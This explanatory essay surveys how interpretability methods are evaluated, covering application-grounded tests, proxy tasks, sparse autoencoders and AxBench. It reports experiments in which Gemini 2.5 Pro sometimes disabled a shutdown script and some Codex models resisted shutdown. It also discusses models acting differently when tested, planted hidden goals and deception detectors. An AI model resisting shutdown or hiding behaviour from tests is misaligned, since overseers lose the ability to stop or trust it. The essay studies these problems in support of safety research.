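A bank could test its explanations by giving them to rejected applicants and counting how many find errors in their records. This test takes time and money, so researchers often settle for tests that take less of both. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* sorts evaluations into three levels by how far they depart from real use.

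The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which a method's intended users try it on their real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with its help, or students get hints on their homework and then take a test. Ideally, researchers also measure how much explanations written by people help with the same task.

In human-grounded evaluation, volunteers do a simplified task. They might see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The bank could ask volunteers which invented applicants its formula would accept.

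Functionally-grounded evaluation does not require human subjects. The bank could count the inputs an explanation mentions and treat fewer as better. This is reasonable only if earlier experiments have shown that people cope better with shorter explanations.

The simpler evaluations therefore depend on the more demanding ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table, with a row for each task, a column for each method, and the method's measured performance in each cell, that would help find which simpler evaluations can stand in for which real tasks. Tasks that look different might need similar explanations. A nurse trying to prevent an error at the bedside and a moderator judging a post both have to decide quickly about one case, while a biologist may have days to study a data set. But each cell requires an experiment with real users.

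### The case for judging by use

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper from May 2026, Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions towards goals outside the field. They count only decisions that people would not have made without those insights. They rate such work by how precisely the researchers describe the action (concreteness) and how well they show that it works (validation). A claim such as "This could inform safety research" scores low on both. Exact instructions that nobody has tried are concrete but not validated.

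It is hard to check the condition that people would not have taken an action without the insight. Orgad and colleagues count the editing method of Meng and colleagues as concrete and well validated because it builds on an account of feed-forward blocks as memories. But Hase and colleagues showed that tracing a fact hardly helps to choose which layer to edit. The method may work largely because of the idea that these blocks are memories, with little help from tracing, but we can't tell which insight mattered from successful edits alone.

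Orgad and colleagues want methods that change a model's output to be compared with prompting and fine-tuning. They also ask whether a finding generalises to other models and inputs, and whether an intervention leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. For explanations, they ask whether the intended audience understands them, gets consistent explanations in similar cases, and makes better decisions. They object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

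Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change of course. The company's mechanistic interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested. The team can't study future models yet, so it chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Its main example is suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal.

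The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown had priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not need to examine the model's activations. However, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so confusion about priorities may not explain the behaviour in every model.

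A proxy task becomes a less informative measure once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

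### What reconstruction scores left out

Sparse autoencoders are the best evidence for judging methods by use, because researchers first improved them by internal measures and only later tested them on tasks. The internal measures were how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations and how few features it needs. One common version, which Barez and colleagues include in their survey, runs the language model on the rebuilt activations and checks how well it still predicts text:

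loss recovery = (rebuilt loss − ablated loss) / (original loss − ablated loss)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts. The ablated loss is the loss after someone replaces the activations with zeros, averages or noise. Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.2 with the activations rebuilt by an autoencoder, and 6.0 with zeros. Zeros raise the loss by 4.0, and the autoencoder avoids 3.8 of that increase, so the recovery is 95 per cent. If averages give a loss of 4.0, the same autoencoder recovers only 90 per cent. Neither percentage measures whether the autoencoder's features could help an auditor.

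Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with lower reconstruction error. In hindsight, the team thinks it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks, because nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been informative but was never likely.

The team learned more from the failure of its prediction that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts that were unlike those in the training data. The sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. The team then lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. According to Google DeepMind, results on unlearning were similarly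 poor.

A separate study of probing reached much the same conclusion. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that probes built on sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat other probes under difficult conditions. The researchers call these results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post. Sparse autoencoders had also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and faulty data sets, but in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods. They warn that better reconstruction may not mean better performance on the tasks people care about.

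### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with rival methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They tested two layers in each of two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. For each layer, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list of labels for sparse-autoencoder features. A language model wrote texts about each concept. Methods that needed training got 144 labelled examples per concept.

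In the steering task, Gemma had to follow an ordinary instruction while a method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero in any category makes the overall score zero, so a method scores zero if Gemma's output is about the bridge but doesn't address the question.

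| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
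| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Prompting steered the model more than five times as well as sparse autoencoders. Even subtracting one average from another worked better than the autoencoders, though not for every concept. It won on 58.7 per cent of concepts, with ties counted as half. (The article's text gives 61.6 per cent, but 58.7 is the average of the four results it lists.)

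Much of the failure at detection came from the published feature labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored those labels and chose whichever feature best matched a set of labelled examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder had often learned a suitable feature, but the published label identified the wrong one. This finding is of little practical use, because anyone with labelled examples can train a linear probe and do slightly better. A sparse autoencoder's advantage is that it works without labelled examples, but a user who has none must rely on the feature labels.

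The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but the worst in the table for steering, so a direction that is useful for detecting a concept can evidently be a poor one for adding it.

The detection test may be too easy. A classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma, scored 0.914. Texts that a language model writes about the Golden Gate Bridge presumably share a lot of vocabulary, so a high score is weak evidence that a method reveals anything about the network.

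Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought the poor labels had made the test unfair to sparse autoencoders. They labelled features with the tags that people add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For instance, a feature that tended to be active in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, steering came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, although prompting remained better.

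So labels were a large part of the problem, but the comparison with LoRA is generous to feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature, while the LoRA score came from the original list of concepts. Someone who wants a model to write about baseball can't switch to a subject the autoencoder represents better. The new labels were also simpler, and prompting improved with them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model. They consider it more useful in research, where it can confirm that a label is correct, than in products.

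### Where sparse autoencoders helped

Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what to look for. In a project on why models make things up, researchers who were not looking for a representation of the model's knowledge found features that were active on the names of people and things the model could recall facts about, or on names it could not. Steering with these features made the model invent answers instead of responding that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know when asked simple questions.

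Google DeepMind therefore regards sparse autoencoders as a powerful tool for discovery, but recommends building a labelled data set once it is clear what to study. Another of its examples of discovery, the extraction of a planted hidden goal, is less convincing. The researchers in that auditing game had training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions came close to searching text by meaning. In the later tests on 56 models, labels from sparse autoencoders helped an auditing agent only in individual cases.

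This record supports testing methods on tasks, since years of better reconstruction scores might not have revealed these results. It also shows that the conclusions depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. AxBench starts from a list of concepts, so it can't measure whether a method finds concepts that nobody had thought of. Sparse autoencoders seem to be best at finding such concepts, and a researcher who relied on AxBench alone would have missed this.

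### Curiosity and its critics

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to Google DeepMind's post with a story about glass. Around 1600, the craftsmen of Murano, near Venice, made spectacles, which were clearly useful. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope from Murano glass and showed Venice's senators distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

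Bau, who co-wrote the work on causal tracing, thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. Until now, humans were the only clear example of rational thought. Researchers can take a neural network apart and inspect every calculation, so they can investigate what thinking, belief and meaning are. Bau thinks they should do this even without a practical reason.

A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, because he hoped to learn whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. The story also fits Google DeepMind's advice better than Bau intended. Before anyone had to rely on Galileo's telescope for evidence of Jupiter's moons, the senators had seen ships through it and could check those sightings when the ships sailed into the harbour.

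A stronger argument is that nobody can predict which findings will be useful. A comment under Google DeepMind's post points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. A more modest example from interpretability is the discovery of induction heads in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B" and then another "A" the model predicts "B". According to Orgad and colleagues, this discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of network.

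Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and thinks some of the field should pursue it, though its own team disagrees about how much. It argues that many researchers already prefer such work, so an additional researcher would probably achieve more with a proxy task. Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample of curiosity-driven researchers, since few people remember those who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. For those who explore anyway, Google DeepMind suggests doing so for about two weeks at most, then looking for a task that could confirm what they found.

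Two weeks would have been too short for one project that the post praises. Researchers supervised by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They explored for a month or two before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They needed this direction before they could ask whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had started with a proxy task, but it attributes the group's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models.

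Orgad and colleagues also allow for exploratory research. For example, the account of feed-forward blocks as memories led to no immediate action but later inspired editing methods. The dispute is therefore mostly about how researchers should divide their time, and citing a few famous discoveries can't settle that question.

### When the task replaces the explanation

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, recommends that researchers commit to either learning about a model or improving a chosen measure. It predicts that whenever they try to do both, improving the measure will take priority. Methods that use a model's internals take more effort but have to compete with methods that don't use them. The post therefore expects the projects that survive to be those that outperform the alternatives, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

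Google DeepMind had already answered part of this by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. If researchers think they know why a model deceives its user, they can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it and test that change. They can also write inputs that should fool the model if their account is correct. Such tests would keep researchers focused on understanding, provided they still run them when an easier metric is available. The blog post expresses doubt that they will, and neither side has evidence of how often researchers choose the easier metric instead.

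For other uses, optimising the result would be a mistake. If the auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had searched for the steering vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they would probably have found one that causes misbehaviour, whatever it represents, and learned little about how the model acts outside tests.

Google DeepMind makes a similar point when describing the work of Lindsey's group. Researchers should try to confirm that a vector suppresses awareness of being tested, and leave the rate of misbehaviour as the outcome to measure. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. In this case, testing whether a vector is useful can't replace testing the explanation.

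### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Some standards apply to an interpretation regardless of its use. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim could fail a test. A reproducible one holds when researchers repeat the analysis, including on inputs unlike the original ones. A predictive one is about what the model will do in conditions nobody has examined yet.

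The main example is a translation model that has to choose a gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then respond to doctors, which would make the model biased, or to men, which would not. More sentences like those in the training data can't show which explanation is right. A few sentences about male nurses or female doctors would help, because the neuron should respond to them differently under each explanation.

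Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods by these standards and find that none meets all of them.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because the features they learn depend on the training data. In one case, a refusal feature that researchers had identified in chats did not carry over to web text. The effect of steering can also vary widely between inputs.

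These verdicts are judgements, and some are debatable. The "yes" for probes seems generous, because reproducibility is supposed to include unfamiliar inputs, and Fomin's probes for detecting attacks on language models were clearly less accurate on data sets left out of their training. Falsifiability is also a property of claims more than of methods. A map of a model's attention is not itself a prediction, but if someone concludes from it that the model relies on a certain word, others can test that claim by removing the word and seeing whether the answer changes.

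### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues turn similar ideas into measurements with five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the parts that a method scores as important have large effects when researchers intervene on them |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers |
| Stability | Whether the result survives new random seeds, other settings and reworded inputs |
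| Causal validity | Whether the identified parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it |

Causal validity is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks that a few attention heads allow a model to choose the right pronoun, which it does with a score of 0.80. Disabling the heads lowers the score to 0.20, and disabling everything else lowers it to 0.48. Then

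necessity = 1 − 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.75

sufficiency = 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60

Specificity compares the effect on the target with the effects on all the behaviours tested. If disabling the heads lowers the pronoun score by 0.60 and two unrelated scores by 0.30 each, then

specificity = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.30) = 0.50

The heads matter a great deal for pronouns but only partly explain how the model handles them, and half of the heads' measured effect is on something else. Barez and colleagues recommend running the same tests on random components for comparison.

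Shared benchmarks let researchers compare interpretability methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has standard tasks for finding circuits, which are sets of components that produce a behaviour together, and for finding the variables a model computes with. Orgad and colleagues note that researchers previously had no way to compare methods for either task. Barez and colleagues list both this benchmark and AxBench as tests of causal validity. Unlike the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, AxBench rewards any intervention that gets a given concept into a good answer, whether or not the model normally uses that route.

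Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework's thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that measuring all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies. They suggest random directions, single neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and supervised probes as baselines, but not prompting or fine-tuning, so a method could do well under this protocol and still perform worse than a one-line prompt. This is close to the grading on a curve that Orgad and colleagues criticise. Barez is an author of all three of these 2026 papers, so the opinions they broadly share are not independent.

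### Passing one kind of test and failing the other

A method can do well by these standards and still not do what its user needs. Causal tracing produces falsifiable claims and tests them, but it is little help to an engineer who has to correct a fact in a model. An autoencoder can recover 95 per cent of a model's loss and still work badly for steering the model.

The reverse also happens, as with a probe that blocks attacks for reasons nobody knows, or the random heat maps in the hotel-review experiment. AxBench is the most extreme case, since its best steering method was a written instruction, which reveals nothing about what happens inside Gemma. If usefulness were the only standard, prompting would be the best interpretability method on that benchmark. Wu and colleagues see interpretability as an advantage of their method over prompting, but their benchmark does not score it.

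Doshi-Velez and Kim sensibly propose choosing between the standards by matching the evaluation to the claimed contribution. An engineer who offers a method for correcting facts has to show that it works better than fine-tuning, but doesn't have to explain the mechanism. A researcher who claims to know how a model retrieves facts has to make predictions that could fail. Finding that fine-tuning is a better way to change those facts is not evidence against the researcher's account. People go wrong when they treat success at one as proof of the other, for example by citing a successful edit as evidence of where a fact was stored.

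The choice is harder when nobody can test the intended use yet. Suppose an auditor wants a detector for deception in models more capable than today's. Those models have provided no confirmed cases to test it on, so the auditor has to use a proxy, such as lies that researchers have trained a current model to tell. A high score on those lies could mean that the detector has learned the wording of the training examples. If researchers can show that it responds to something the model uses to deceive, across several models and kinds of lie, the auditor has more reason to expect it to work on more capable models.
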